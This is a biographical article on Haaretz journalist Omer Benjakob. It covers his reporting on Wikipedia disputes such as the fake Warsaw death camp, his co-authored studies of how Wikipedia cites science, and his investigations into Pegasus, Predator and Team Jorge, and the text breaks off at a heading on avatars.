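# Omer Benjakob: Haaretz journalist and Wikipedia researcher

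## Education and first years reporting on Wikipedia, to 2020

Omer Benjakob is an Israeli-American journalist at the newspaper Haaretz, where he covers disinformation, spyware and the politics of technology. He has also published academic studies of how Wikipedia records science. His journalism and research both began with Wikipedia, which was the subject of his master's thesis and his early reporting, before he turned to spyware.

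### Education and posts at Haaretz

Benjakob comes from New York and grew up in Tel Aviv. He holds a B.A. in political science and philosophy and an M.A. in philosophy of science, according to the speaker biography in Digital Rosh's *Uncover the Dark World of Disinformation as a Service*. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. He took the M.A. at Tel Aviv University's Cohn Institute with a thesis called "Debugging the Enlightenment", a history of Wikipedia and of encyclopedias made for computers and the web. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Free Market of Ideas* supports the university and the field, describing him as a journalist and a student of philosophy and the history of science at Tel Aviv. He was then studying where Wikipedia gets its information with Rona Aviram, a biology research student, which led to the peer-reviewed studies.

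Benjakob worked at Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper with Hebrew and English editions, as a senior editor and, from 2015, as its self-appointed Wikipedia correspondent. The English edition has had its own editor in chief, a post Avi Scharf once held, according to the European Press Prize's *Omer Benjakob*. Some reporters write for both editions, including the political correspondent profiled in the Reuters Institute's *Michael Hauser Tov*. Benjakob was clearly working for the English edition by January 2021, when the author note to Columbia Journalism Review's *Wikipedia is twenty. It's time to start covering it better* gave his job as "tech and cyber reporter and editor for Haaretz in English".

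### Reading the back pages

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. Each article has a public edit history, which records what each account or anonymous user changed and when, and a talk page where editors argue over wording and sources. They base their arguments on a rule called verifiability, which requires factual claims to have a reputable source that a reader can check. A second rule, notability, determines which subjects get an article, usually by whether reliable publications have covered them at length. Volunteer administrators can delete a page or lock it during a dispute.

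A dispute over a fact on Wikipedia leaves a dated record, including the reasons people gave at the time. Benjakob's reporting consisted largely of reading these records as evidence about politics.

In July 2017, investigators appointed by Pakistan's Supreme Court to examine corruption claims against Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's family rejected a set of papers as falsified. The papers were dated February 2006 but used Microsoft's Calibri typeface, which its creator said came into widespread commercial use only a year later (Taipei Times, 2017). People began changing Wikipedia's page on the font. They made 35 revisions on 11 July alone, according to The Express Tribune's *'Fontgate': Wikipedia halts edits on its page on Microsoft's 'Calibri' font* (2017), and administrators locked the article until 18 July. On 12 July, the newspaper Dawn cited Wikipedia for the font's release date and noted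 the repeated changes to the page.

Benjakob's report for Haaretz treated Wikipedia as part of the story because its entry on a typeface was being used as evidence that a key document was fake. Bri and Saqib (2017) quoted a line from the report in *Concern about access and fairness, Foundation expenditures, and relationship to real-world politics*, published in The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. They also listed the Guardian, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera among the outlets that covered the affair.

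That November, Benjakob (2017) reported in *A Respected Scientist Comes Out Against Evolution* on the deletion of Wikipedia's page on Günter Bechly, a German palaeontologist known for work on dragonfly wings and, until 2016, a curator at Stuttgart's natural history museum. Bechly had publicly endorsed intelligent design, the doctrine that modern science alone cannot explain life on Earth, and had joined its main American promoter, the Discovery Institute. Some editors then asked whether he met Wikipedia's notability standard for academics.

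Benjakob reconstructed the debate from its page. Bechly's defenders pointed to his citation record and to the species named after him. Many of them used new or long-inactive accounts, and they cast votes, although English Wikipedia settles deletions by weighing arguments. Experienced editors suspected canvassing, the forbidden practice of recruiting outsiders to sway a discussion. Someone then posted the debate on an internal forum for combating conspiracy theories, which brought in many veteran editors who wanted the page deleted. The creationist side called that canvassing too, without success. An administrator deleted the page on 6 October, a week after the debate began, and wrote that Bechly's views had no bearing on his notability and that the case for his notability was weaker than the case against it.

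Benjakob took a side in the article. He called intelligent design a pseudoscience and wrote that talk of "evolution warriors" had revealed the defenders' true intentions, though some comments by strangers are weak evidence for that. But he quoted the comments and the ruling, and reproduced the deleted page, which was no longer on Wikipedia, so readers could judge for themselves.

Wikipedia's *Press coverage 2019* lists Benjakob's report of 13 January 2019 that Venezuela had blocked Wikipedia after an edit "ousted" Nicolás Maduro. The Forward's *Omer Benjakob (Haaretz)* carries a lighter story about Twitter users who, because of something in Hebrew Wikipedia, scolded William Shatner for not visiting Jewish relatives.

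### The fake death camp in Warsaw

Benjakob's *The Fake Nazi Death Camp*, the report that his later biographies single out, appeared on 4 October 2019. It showed that for nearly fifteen years English Wikipedia had described an extermination camp that never existed. According to the article "Warsaw concentration camp", the Germans had gassed Poles in a tunnel near the Warsaw West railway station, beginning on 17 October 1943, and some estimates put the dead well above 212,000. infoDOCKET reprinted these figures from the report under the same title.

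Havi Dreifuss, a Tel Aviv University historian and an expert at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institute, told Benjakob that the Germans had built a real camp on the ruins of the Warsaw ghetto. They brought in Jewish prisoners, mostly from Hungary, Greece and Italy, to clear what remained. The claims about gas chambers and a huge death toll were false, and Benjakob thought they had lasted so long because editors found them mixed with facts.

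The additions came from Maria Trzcińska, a judge who had served on the communist government's commission on Nazi crimes. She argued that the Germans had turned a road tunnel on Józef Bem Street into a giant gas chamber. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), the state body that researches such crimes, appointed two researchers who discredited the theory. Bogusław Kopka published a critical book in 2007. Zygmunt Walkowski, who works from wartime photographs and film, found that the ventilation shafts essential to the theory were built decades after the war.

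Benjakob used the edit histories to trace several ways the claims got past Wikipedia's rule requiring sources. Editors arrived at the death toll partly by taking a daily number of victims from a single uncorroborated witness in Trzcińska's book and multiplying it by the number of days the camp had operated. An editor called Poeticbent added the toll to another article, "Nazi crimes against the Polish nation", and cited an IPN press release. The release merely quoted a local association that wanted a monument to the camp's victims and promoted Trzcińska's book, but readers who glanced at the footnote would see a state institute cited as the source. A third article cited Wikipedia's own page on the camp for the Warsaw figure.

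Volunteers translated the page into a dozen languages, and the false claims drew more than 500,000 views in English, according to the European Jewish Congress' *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*. German editors removed the error quickly. Even Polish editors had marked the death toll as contested and stopped calling the place an extermination camp about three years before English-language editors did. Jan Grabowski, a Polish-Canadian historian at the University of Ottawa, told Benjakob this was because nationalists already dominated the debate in Polish and wanted to reach foreign readers.

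The correction began with an essay by Christian Davies in the London Review of Books in May 2019. His list of the ways Trzcińska's supporters had kept her theory alive included "Wikipedia entries amended". *How to use or abuse Wikipedia for fun or profit* (Smallbones, Indy beetle and 3family6, 2019) reports that the editor Halibutt created the article in August 2004. K.e.coffman made the first repair on 5 and 6 May 2019, and Icewhiz intervened on 27 and 28 August. The first repair came about fourteen years and nine months after the article was created, a little less than the "more than 15 years" given in The Algemeiner's *Wikipedia’s ‘Longest-Running Hoax’ About Fake Warsaw Death Camp Revealed* (2019).

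Icewhiz, an Israeli editor who would not give his real name, had followed the phrase in Davies's essay into one related article after another, and he took the story to Haaretz. He said openly that he had all but lost a long fight with a group of Polish editors and wanted a newspaper report he could cite against them. In September 2019 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest panel for disputes between editors, barred him from the subject of Poland and the Holocaust. By the end of October he had been banned indefinitely for harassing other editors outside the site.

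Icewhiz, the main source, had a stake in publication. Benjakob disclosed this, describing Icewhiz's combative style, aggressively pro-Israel position and "personal vendetta", and argued that none of it made the claims false. He was right about the camp, since the historians' evidence doesn't depend on Icewhiz. The report also argued more broadly that Polish nationalists appeared to be working together to clean up their country's wartime record across hundreds of articles. Its reliance on Icewhiz matters more here, because he supplied most of the examples. Icewhiz put the group at six or seven people, while Grabowski had heard of hundreds.

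Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist who edits as Piotrus and whom Icewhiz had accused of overstating Polish rescue of Jews, responded in the report. He granted "a grain of truth" but denied any conspiracy, called the errors "minuscule and hardly widespread", and said that the camp article was wrong but not a hoax. After publication, as Smallbones and colleagues recount, he objected that he had never authorised the interview and that Haaretz had let Icewhiz's false statements stand. Benjakob had written that Konieczny and Poeticbent "reworked" articles on Jewish ghettos to stress rescue. In the discussion under the article by Smallbones and colleagues, Konieczny replied that the two of them had created those articles from nothing, his own largely from a Yad Vashem web page and a university press book. He also wrote that tens of thousands of errors like the Warsaw one probably remained on Wikipedia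 and blamed inexperienced editors, which seems inconsistent with his earlier description of the errors as "minuscule".

Whether the article was a hoax depends on whether its writers knew it was false. Halibutt had died and could not answer. Konieczny argued that in 2004 few people had discredited Trzcińska's theory and that an editor could easily have missed those who had. Another editor, François Robere, replied that the IPN had announced in 2003, after an eighteen-month investigation, that it could find no evidence for her claims. That makes the first version of the article careless, but it doesn't show that Halibutt knew the theory was false. The press-release footnote looks worse, but the edit history shows only what an editor did, not what the editor knew. Benjakob's evidence therefore doesn't establish that the article was a hoax. Smallbones and colleagues chose "misinformation" and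 left the word "hoax" to Icewhiz and Haaretz.

Two weeks later, Haaretz itself published a different objection, by the historian Daniel Blatman. He pointed out that the false claims had stayed up under several Polish governments, including some that acknowledged Polish complicity in the Holocaust. He concluded that Wikipedia was at fault and that the episode was not a Polish campaign.

An academic study later supported the wider thesis. It examined two dozen articles and more than 300 of Wikipedia's back pages, and found dozens of distortions that together favoured a Polish nationalist account, according to Klein's (2023) summary, *The Shocking Truth about Wikipedia’s Holocaust Disinformation*. The study is better documented than Benjakob's newspaper report but not fully independent of it, because Klein's co-author, Grabowski, was one of Benjakob's two main experts in 2019. Benjakob has since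 been developing the story into a documentary podcast, "How Do You Fake a Death Camp", according to the speaker biography in iMEdD's *Omer Benjakob*.

### Writing about the coverage of Wikipedia

Outside Haaretz, Benjakob wrote about Wikipedia for WIRED UK. He and Stephen Harrison, a lawyer who wrote a column about the encyclopedia for Slate, then wrote a chapter on how other journalists had covered it. It is the second chapter of *Wikipedia @ 20*, which Reagle and Koerner edited and MIT Press published in 2020. *From Anarchy to Wikiality, Glaring Bias to Good Cop* (Benjakob and Harrison, 2021) is an updated version for The Signpost.

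Benjakob and Harrison divide the coverage into four periods. Until about 2005 reporters treated Wikipedia as a curiosity and measured it against Britannica, a habit that faded after the journal Nature found in December 2005 that the two were comparably accurate on science. From 2005 to 2008 the press worried about Wikipedia's effect on truth. The comedian Stephen Colbert coined "wikiality" for a reality that the majority decides, and critics lamented the decline of the expert. Between 2011 and 2017 the press largely accepted the encyclopedia and asked who was writing it, prompted by a survey in which fewer than 13 per cent of the contributors who responded were women. From 2018 the press cast Wikipedia as the "good cop" of the internet, a phrase from a Washington Post headline. They attribute this last change less to Wikipedia, whose model had not changed, than to Donald Trump's presidency,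 the pandemic and the worsening reputation of the social media companies.

The scheme is a persuasive account of how press attitudes to Wikipedia changed, but it is based on a selection of mostly American and British headlines, not a count of articles. None of its periods covers 2009 or 2010. Benjakob and his co-author say that the categories are not rigid.

In an essay published in the Columbia Journalism Review on 14 January 2021, they drew on this history to advise reporters to stop describing Wikipedia as a free-for-all and to explain its editing restrictions. On the most contentious pages, such as Donald Trump's, only editors with at least 30 days of activity and 500 edits can change the text directly. They also advised reporters to stop writing that "Wikipedia" has decided or banned something when a group of volunteers has reached a temporary consensus. In the same essay, they mistakenly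 wrote that the physicist Donna Strickland, whose missing Wikipedia page had made news in 2018, won the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

Wikipedia's editors soon cited the essay in the encyclopedia's article about Wikipedia, which Benjakob and Harrison noted with some amusement. Icewhiz had likewise counted on Wikipedia citing Haaretz's coverage when he went to the newspaper. Volunteer editors often tell journalists to fix an error themselves instead of writing about it. In The Signpost, Benjakob and Harrison asked them to point reporters to the disputes that matter. They also proposed a special status for journalists who cover Wikipedia, with read-only access to deleted articles and censored edits, which only administrators can see.

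## Academic research on Wikipedia and science, 2018 to 2025

Benjakob used Wikipedia's edit histories as evidence about politics in his reporting and as evidence about science in his academic work with Rona Aviram, a biologist then at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. Aviram did her doctorate there from 2015 to 2020, on the body's daily rhythms and metabolism, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. Hebrew University's *Dr. Rona Aviram* describes how her interests then moved from laboratory biology to how scientists produce knowledge. She is now a lecturer in communication studies, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Rona Aviram*.

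Their shared idea is that Wikipedia keeps a dated record of a scientific field as it grows. Old versions of an article show how editors explained the field at a given time, and the references show which papers they relied on. A historian can follow a single passage through years of revision, which is hard with scientific papers because each is a separate text.

### Two articles on the body clock

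Benjakob and Aviram first tried this on Aviram's subject, circadian clocks, the internal mechanisms that give living things a roughly daily rhythm. For *A Clockwork Wikipedia* (2018), published in the Journal of Biological Rhythms, they traced a decade of changes to the articles "Circadian clock" and "Circadian rhythm" and read the debates behind them. They wanted to know who the editors were and how they had dealt with discoveries that changed biologists' understanding of the clock.

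Half of the papers cited were added to the article five years or more after publication. Schmidt, Kircheis and colleagues (2023) explain in *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9* that Benjakob and Aviram thought the delay in adding some key findings largely matched the pace of the field. The article might cover a discovery fully only after biologists had revised their general account of how clocks work.

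Vandals attacked the pages, but other editors removed errors and kept the text up to date. Benjakob and Aviram called this "mob review" and compared it to peer review with no entry requirement. They also identified some of the editors. The most prominent, Hordaland, was Beth MacDonald, who had a sleep disorder and no scientific training, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. She had taught herself the research literature and wrote to doctors and other professionals to keep up with it. Benjakob and Aviram called such people "citizen encyclopedists".

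MacDonald is a good example of what an amateur can do, but two articles with such an unusually devoted editor can't show how Wikipedia treats science as a whole.

### Sources during the first wave of COVID-19

The next study, *Citation needed?* (Benjakob, Aviram and Sobel, 2022), covered far more articles. It appeared in the journal GigaScience and examined the sources behind English Wikipedia's coronavirus coverage up to May 2020. Jonathan Sobel, a data scientist at the Weizmann Institute and the Technion in Haifa, wrote the software and analysed the data.

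They identified academic sources by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper. A volunteer group on Wikipedia, WikiProject COVID-19, oversaw 1,695 articles, of which only 149 cited anything with a DOI. Sobel and his co-authors then searched from the other direction. They took 30,720 coronavirus papers and preprints from Europe PMC, a database of biomedical literature, and looked for them in the whole of English Wikipedia. This added 82 articles and brought the corpus to 231. (A caption in the supplement gives 91 additional articles, which doesn't fit the total.)

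This selection left out 1,546 of the project's articles, or 91 per cent, because they had no academic source. The paper's findings about academic references therefore describe the best-sourced part of the coverage.

Wikipedia editors had cited 0.42 per cent of the coronavirus papers, or roughly 130. The 231 articles cited 2,626 different academic works, and 13 per cent of the academic references were to Nature, Science, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. The authors also compared how many of the cited works were free to read and how many were preprints.

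| Set of academic works | Open access | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Cited in the 231 coronavirus articles | 39% | about 1% (27 works) |
| Cited anywhere in English Wikipedia | about 29% | 1.5% |
| Coronavirus literature in Europe PMC | 63% | 12.3% |

Benjakob and colleagues concluded that editors clearly preferred open-access papers and made little use of preprints. The figures support this less well than it seems. The open-access share was higher than in the rest of Wikipedia but well below that of the coronavirus literature. Most of the 2,626 cited works were not recent coronavirus research, so few could have been coronavirus preprints. A fairer comparison would use only the 130 or so coronavirus papers that editors cited. If all 27 preprints were among them, preprints made up about a fifth of that group, which is more than their share of the literature. Preprints were rare in the reference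 lists, but that doesn't show that editors avoided them when writing about the new virus.

Some figures changed before publication. In a July 2021 summary of the preprint, also titled *Citation needed?*, Wilson and Coates (2021) put the open-access share at almost a third.

#### SciScore and latency

Benjakob and his co-authors used two measures that recur in the later work. SciScore is the academic share of an article's references:

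SciScore = number of DOIs ÷ number of all references

The article "Trump administration communication during the COVID-19 pandemic" had 244 footnotes and cited one academic paper, on quarantine law, giving it a SciScore of 1 ÷ 244, or about 0.004. Fifteen articles scored a perfect 1, and the high scorers included pages on the enzymes furin and TMPRSS2. The average score was 0.48 for articles created before 2020 and 0.14 for those created during the pandemic. Many of the new pages covered the outbreak in a particular country or its social effects, and their editors relied on news reports. Across the corpus, only 16 per cent of more than 21,000 references were to academic journals.

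The score is easy to compute and compare but crude. It counts a World Health Organization report without a DOI the same as a tabloid story, and a bioRxiv preprint the same as a paper in Nature. An article with a single reference can score 1.

Latency is the time between a paper's publication and its first citation in a given Wikipedia article:

Latency = date of citation in the article − date of publication

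The mean latency in the coronavirus corpus was 10.2 years, compared with 8.7 for Wikipedia as a whole. More than 500 citations had a latency of about 17 years, which suggests they were to research from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004. The oldest paper cited was a 1923 study of herd immunity, whose latency was at least 77 years because Wikipedia began in 2001.

Benjakob and colleagues described the coronavirus articles as slower than average, but a long latency needn't mean editors were slow. An editor who opened a page in 2020 and cited a 2003 SARS paper that same day would produce a latency of 17 years. They argued more convincingly that old papers and old articles formed a "scientific infrastructure" into which editors could fit new findings. The article on coronaviruses dates from 2003, and much of the text on the drug chloroquine survived when editors added material about COVID-19.

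#### Did Wikipedia fend off disinformation?

Benjakob and his co-authors also concluded that Wikipedia had "successfully fended off COVID-19 disinformation". They credited a strict rule that asks editors to support medical claims with reviews of research instead of single studies, and the volunteers who enforced it. Administrators had also locked important pages, so newcomers could change them only through an experienced editor. In the team's network of articles linked by shared academic sources, four of the six best-connected pages were locked.

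This is a plausible account of how Wikipedia might have kept disinformation out, but the study didn't test it. The researchers measured where the references came from. They did not systematically check whether the text was true or matched its sources, and they did not count false edits or measure how long they lasted. They read the changes to some articles, but only for what they called anecdotal context. They also did not compare locked pages with similar unlocked ones.

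A respectable source doesn't guarantee a true claim, as Benjakob had found with the press-release footnote in the Warsaw death camp case.

The medical rule also did not apply to pages on the pandemic's politics and social effects, which had the lowest SciScores. Those pages can contain disinformation too, such as false claims about a government's conduct. The study shows that Wikipedia's medical pages had good sources during the first wave, which probably made false medical claims harder to keep in an article. How many of these claims got in, and how long they stayed, remains unknown.

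### CRISPR as a test case

In *Wikipedia as a tool for contemporary history of science*, published in PLOS ONE in September 2023, Benjakob, Guley and colleagues turned the approach into a method for other historians. They tested it on CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists have adapted into a tool for editing genes. CRISPR suited the test because nearly all of the field's growth has happened since Wikipedia began.

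The method starts with a search term, in this case "CRISPR", which in June 2022 appeared in 720 English Wikipedia articles, mostly in passing. A program called WikiCorpusBuilder kept the 10 articles with the word in their title and another 41 with it in a section title. It also collected each article's creation date, size, number of edits and references. The researchers then chose the main article, "CRISPR", for close reading and compared versions of it a year apart, or at shorter intervals where they wanted more detail.

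The filter is simple enough for anyone to repeat, but it can miss important pages. It excluded the biography of George Church, one of the first scientists to use CRISPR to edit genes in mammalian cells, because none of its section titles contained the word "CRISPR".

In June 2005 Wikipedia's main article on CRISPR was a single paragraph that described a stretch of bacterial DNA and mentioned neither immunity nor gene editing. In 2007 the biologist Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria. Two months after their paper went online, an editor cited it and changed the text from "it is proposed" to "it was proposed, and more recently demonstrated". The article did not cite two earlier papers, which had proposed the same idea in 2005 based on computer analysis, until 2011.

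Gene editing first appeared in Wikipedia's CRISPR article in April 2013, when a user called Genomeengineering added the 2012 paper by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later won the Nobel Prize, and two 2013 papers on editing mammalian cells. It was the account's only edit. That November the section "Possible applications" became "Applications". A section on patents followed in March 2014, a few weeks after Doudna and Charpentier's patent application was published. In 2019 editors moved it to a new article, "CRISPR gene editing".

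The researchers also examined what editors had removed. In December 2005 the article described *Cas1* as the "most important" of the genes associated with CRISPR. By July 2010 editors had softened this to "appears to be", and from March 2011 they no longer linked the gene's importance to how common it was. Biologists had come to see *Cas1* as less central, though no one had disproved anything about it. A current textbook wouldn't record that change, which is perhaps the best argument for using Wikipedia as a historical source.

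The numbers fit this account. In 2022 the main article had 208 sources, a SciScore of 0.92 and a median latency of 1.7 years. Its SciScore had fallen between about 2013 and 2018, when editors began citing patents and news reports about the legal fight over them. The researchers also ran the program on "Circadian", which returned 138 articles, and on "Coronavirus", which returned 306. In the circadian set, the number of new articles peaked every second year, probably because students in a university course were contributing to Wikipedia. A rise in new articles therefore doesn't always reflect a development in the science.

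The CRISPR study was also an easy test of the method, because the researchers already knew the field's history and looked for signs of it in the edits. One successful case isn't enough to establish whether the method can uncover something historians don't already know.

### Other studies of the same articles

Two papers by a group of German researchers are relevant to the method, although both cite only the 2018 study. Schmidt and colleagues published one of them four months before the PLOS ONE paper. They searched every revision of English Wikipedia for 20,585 publications on CRISPR, then focused on eleven articles.

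Their results support Benjakob and his co-authors on important points. They too found that the key gene-editing papers of 2012 and 2013 entered the main article on the same day in April 2013. They listed the 60 publications that appear most often in histories of CRISPR and found 48 of them in the Wikipedia articles. This is stronger evidence than a few well-chosen edits, because the list came from outside Wikipedia.

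But Schmidt and colleagues also found that editors had added many older papers in two bursts, in 2010 and 2014, and concluded that latency depends partly on how active editors are at the time. Latency is therefore a risky measure of how fast a field is moving, because a sudden effort to tidy up the references could change it without any change in the science. Benjakob and his co-authors used it this way when they contrasted CRISPR's 1.7 years with five years for circadian clocks.

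The two groups also disagree on when the article gained its first section on the history of CRISPR. Benjakob and colleagues dated it to 2011 and treated it as a sign that the field had become old enough to have a history. Schmidt and colleagues dated it to 2010. The discrepancy may have come from comparing versions a year apart.

The same five researchers then studied which scientists the articles name. *Who are the “Heroes of CRISPR”?* (Simons, Kircheis and colleagues, 2024) tracked every addition and removal of a researcher's name in "CRISPR" and "CRISPR gene editing" to the end of 2020. Thirty-six names had appeared at some point, and only about half remained at the end.

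Some of the disputes were about credit and money. In February 2015 one editor tried three times to add a 600-word comparison of rival patent claims that favoured the team of Feng Zhang, the main competitor of Doudna and Charpentier. Other editors deleted it each time. In July 2018 an editor who claimed to be a CRISPR scientist tried to add findings from papers that included their own work. Other editors objected that this was self-promotion, and a long argument followed. Simons and colleagues concluded that editors settled such disputes by power as well as by argument, and that some ended only because one outnumbered editor gave up.

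This complicates the claim by Benjakob and his co-authors that Wikipedia documents the consensus about a field as it forms. In a workshop summary that was also called *Wikipedia as a tool for contemporary history of science*, Aviram and Benjakob wrote that the articles had recorded the fights over patents and credit "in a blow-by-blow manner". The edit history does preserve those fights, but a reader who compares yearly versions of the text will miss an insertion that lasted minutes. Benjakob and his co-authors acknowledged that their PLOS ONE study did not examine the talk pages systematically. Simons and colleagues therefore give historians good reason to use Wikipedia's archive, provided they read the failed edits as well as the successful ones.

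### Later papers, affiliations and degrees

Benjakob and Aviram next wrote two papers on climate. *High Impact*, a 2023 preprint with three of their CRISPR co-authors, Louise Jouveshomme, Matthieu Collet and Ariane Augustoni, uses Wikipedia's sources and edit history to follow two decades of climate change research. The second paper, with Or Aleksandrowicz of the Technion's architecture faculty, is about what became of efforts to reduce the urban heat island, the tendency of cities to be hotter than the land around them. Aviram's CV, whose latest entries date from 2025, lists the first as a preprint and the second as "submitted".

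Benjakob is the first author of the circadian, coronavirus, CRISPR and climate papers. Aviram describes herself as principal investigator on all but the coronavirus study, for which she and Sobel were the corresponding authors. She and Benjakob were the corresponding authors for the CRISPR preprint.

Benjakob's affiliations moved from Tel Aviv to Paris. In the October 2021 preprint of *Citation needed?* (Benjakob, Aviram and Sobel, 2021), he listed only Tel Aviv University's Cohn Institute, where he had studied. The published paper of January 2022 adds the Center for Research and Interdisciplinarity (CRI), a Paris institute then attached to the Université de Paris. In the preprint of the CRISPR study, he no longer listed the Cohn Institute, and both Paris institutions appeared under their newer names, the Learning Planet Institute (LPI) and Université Paris Cité. Most of the new co-authors,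 including Olha Guley and Ariel Linder, had the same Paris affiliations. Roy Amit was at the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design in Jerusalem.

Benjakob's biographies mention a research fellowship at the Paris institute, but the papers don't show whether it paid for his work. In the coronavirus paper, Benjakob and colleagues thanked the Placide Nicod foundation for supporting Sobel and the Azrieli Foundation for Aviram's fellowship, but listed no funder for Benjakob. They declared as a competing interest that he was a Haaretz journalist who had written about Wikipedia.

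The biographies list an M.A. as his highest degree. He still gave the Cohn Institute as his affiliation on a paper in January 2022, but that doesn't show whether he was studying for a further degree.

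## From technology editor to investigator of spyware and disinformation, 2021 to 2023

While the studies of Wikipedia were appearing, Benjakob's job at Haaretz changed. His page describes him as technology editor and reporter for the English edition until 2022, and as cyber and disinformation reporter after that. His Columbia Journalism Review author note of January 2021 adds "cyber" to the first title. By 2023 his biographies had dropped "editor". The European Press Prize called him an investigative journalist that year, and Bettoni's *Reporting surveillance* (2023), an interview published on 16 October, placed him on a new desk covering technology, politics and national security. He had already begun to cover spyware by around 2021, when his title was "technology and cyber editor".

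### Project Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group makes and sells to governments. Once it is on a phone, NSO's client can read the owner's messages, even in encrypted apps, and turn on the microphone and camera. NSO says Pegasus is meant for use against people suspected of serious crime and terrorism.

Forbidden Stories, a Paris non-profit that coordinates investigations by many newsrooms, and Amnesty International obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. According to Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021), NSO's clients had selected these numbers for surveillance since 2016. More than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations worked on the list and began publishing their findings on 18 July 2021.

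They identified the people behind about 1,000 of the numbers. DW reported that these people included 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. One Moroccan client had selected over 10,000 numbers in two years. Travère (2021) found in *The rise and fall of NSO Group* that Mexican agencies had selected more than 15,000 in 2016 and 2017, including those of the wife, three sons and cardiologist of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then a presidential candidate.

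NSO replied that this could not be a list of Pegasus targets. It said the reporters had misread data from a routine service for looking up phones on a network, which has many other uses. *The NSO "Surveillance List"*, an article in a journalist's newsletter, Zero Day, also urged caution because nothing on the list showed whether anyone had spied on a given phone. The partners described the list differently. The Guardian wrote that "it is believed" the numbers belonged to people of interest to NSO's clients, while Forbidden Stories stated as fact that clients had chosen them for surveillance.

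The best evidence came from phones examined by Amnesty's technical team, which found an infection or an attempted one on 37 of them. Forbidden Stories gives this as 85 per cent of cases, which implies a sample of about 44. Such a high rate would be very hard to explain if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus, but it can't show how many of the other 50,000 phones NSO's clients attacked.

The project also examined Israel's part in the trade. NSO needs an export licence from the defence ministry, and several sources said Israeli officials had pushed for Saudi Arabia to become a client despite NSO's hesitation. The company's lawyer denied that it took direction from the government on customers. Benjakob told Bettoni that through the project he had come to see spyware as a weapon that states trade for political reasons. He had also concluded from it that newsrooms needed to work together, because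 a firm might develop a product in Israel and sell it through a Belgian businessman to a client in Indonesia.

Forbidden Stories lists Haaretz and its business daily TheMarker as a single partner and does not say what each reporter did. Benjakob's biographies call him a member of the investigation but don't connect him to any particular finding.

### Flight of the Predator

Benjakob's next large spyware investigation, *Flight of the Predator*, was about a competitor of NSO. It appeared on 30 November 2022, according to the digital rights organisation SMEX. The Greek investigative outlet inside story credits it jointly to itself, Haaretz and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that led the work.

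The report describes a Cessna business jet's flight from Cyprus to Khartoum on 18 May 2022, where it stayed for 45 minutes. Two jeeps from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese militia with a record of atrocities in Darfur, were waiting for it. Three sources told the reporters that the plane carried surveillance technology made in the European Union. An RSF commander said the militia then smuggled the equipment to Darfur so that the army, its rival for power, could not seize it.

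The reporters had identified the jet from a selfie posted by an engineer at Intellexa, the company that sells the Predator spyware, which showed a cabin with grey leather and mahogany fittings. The reporters compared hundreds of flight records with passenger lists, company filings and employment records, and connected the plane to Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander who had built Intellexa from firms in several countries. A leaked proposal from mid-2022 offered a version of the spyware for $8 million, including 100 successful infections and surveillance of up to ten phones at once.

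Documents and photographs support the link between the plane and Dilian's business. The evidence for what the plane carried is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. Intellexa, Dilian and the RSF did not respond to requests for comment. SMEX called the delivery illegal, but this remains unproven because the Greek and Cypriot authorities would not tell the reporters whether Intellexa had ever applied for an export licence.

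The same company was at the centre of a scandal in Greece. Someone had infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a business reporter, with Predator, and the Greek intelligence agency had tapped his calls a year earlier. The opposition leader Nikos Androulakis received the same infected message, and the agency admitted that it had spied on him too. The government denied any part in the Predator attacks. In August 2022 the head of the agency and the prime minister's nephew, who oversaw the agency, resigned.

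Anette Hoffmann, a Clingendael Institute researcher quoted in the report, warned that the spyware would increase the risk of civil war in Sudan. The RSF and the army went to war the following spring. ADF's *Sudan's Warring Parties Fight to Control Information* (2023) retold the story of the flight in the context of the war, but its account of the delivery came from Lighthouse Reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither account shows that Predator helped to cause the war.

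The European Press Prize shortlisted the investigation in 2023, naming Benjakob and Avi Scharf, the former editor of Haaretz's English edition. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports says its findings contributed to sanctions by the United States Treasury.

### Undercover with Team Jorge

By the time the Predator report came out, Benjakob had spent months posing as someone else to investigate a group that sold online disinformation campaigns. The group called itself Team Jorge, after its leader's alias. The name had appeared in emails from Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, but the press had never identified the man behind it.

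The investigation was part of Story Killers, a Forbidden Stories project that continued the work of Gauri Lankesh, an Indian journalist who was investigating disinformation when she was murdered in 2017. Frédéric Métézeau of Radio France made the first approach in the summer of 2022, and Benjakob and Gur Megiddo of TheMarker soon joined him. They reached Jorge through a chain of consultants and former intelligence officers. According to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, they claimed to represent a client in Chad who wanted to delay the October election, perhaps indefinitely, to protect his business.

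*Hacking, Extortion, Election Interference* (Benjakob and Megiddo, 2023) reports six meetings. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) reports three online and one at the group's office in Modi'in, Israel. Andrzejewski counted only meetings that Jorge himself attended, and he missed some, which probably explains the difference. The reporters secretly recorded the meetings. Jorge asked for at least 6 million euros and said that a full presidential campaign normally cost 15 million. Chad did postpone its election by two years, but the reporters had ended that discussion in August and never bought anything.

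They saw Jorge's face at the December meeting in Modi'in. He was Tal Hanan, a former explosives specialist in the Israeli special forces who ran a registered security company called Demoman. His real name had already appeared in a 2015 email in the Cambridge Analytica files.

#### The avatars

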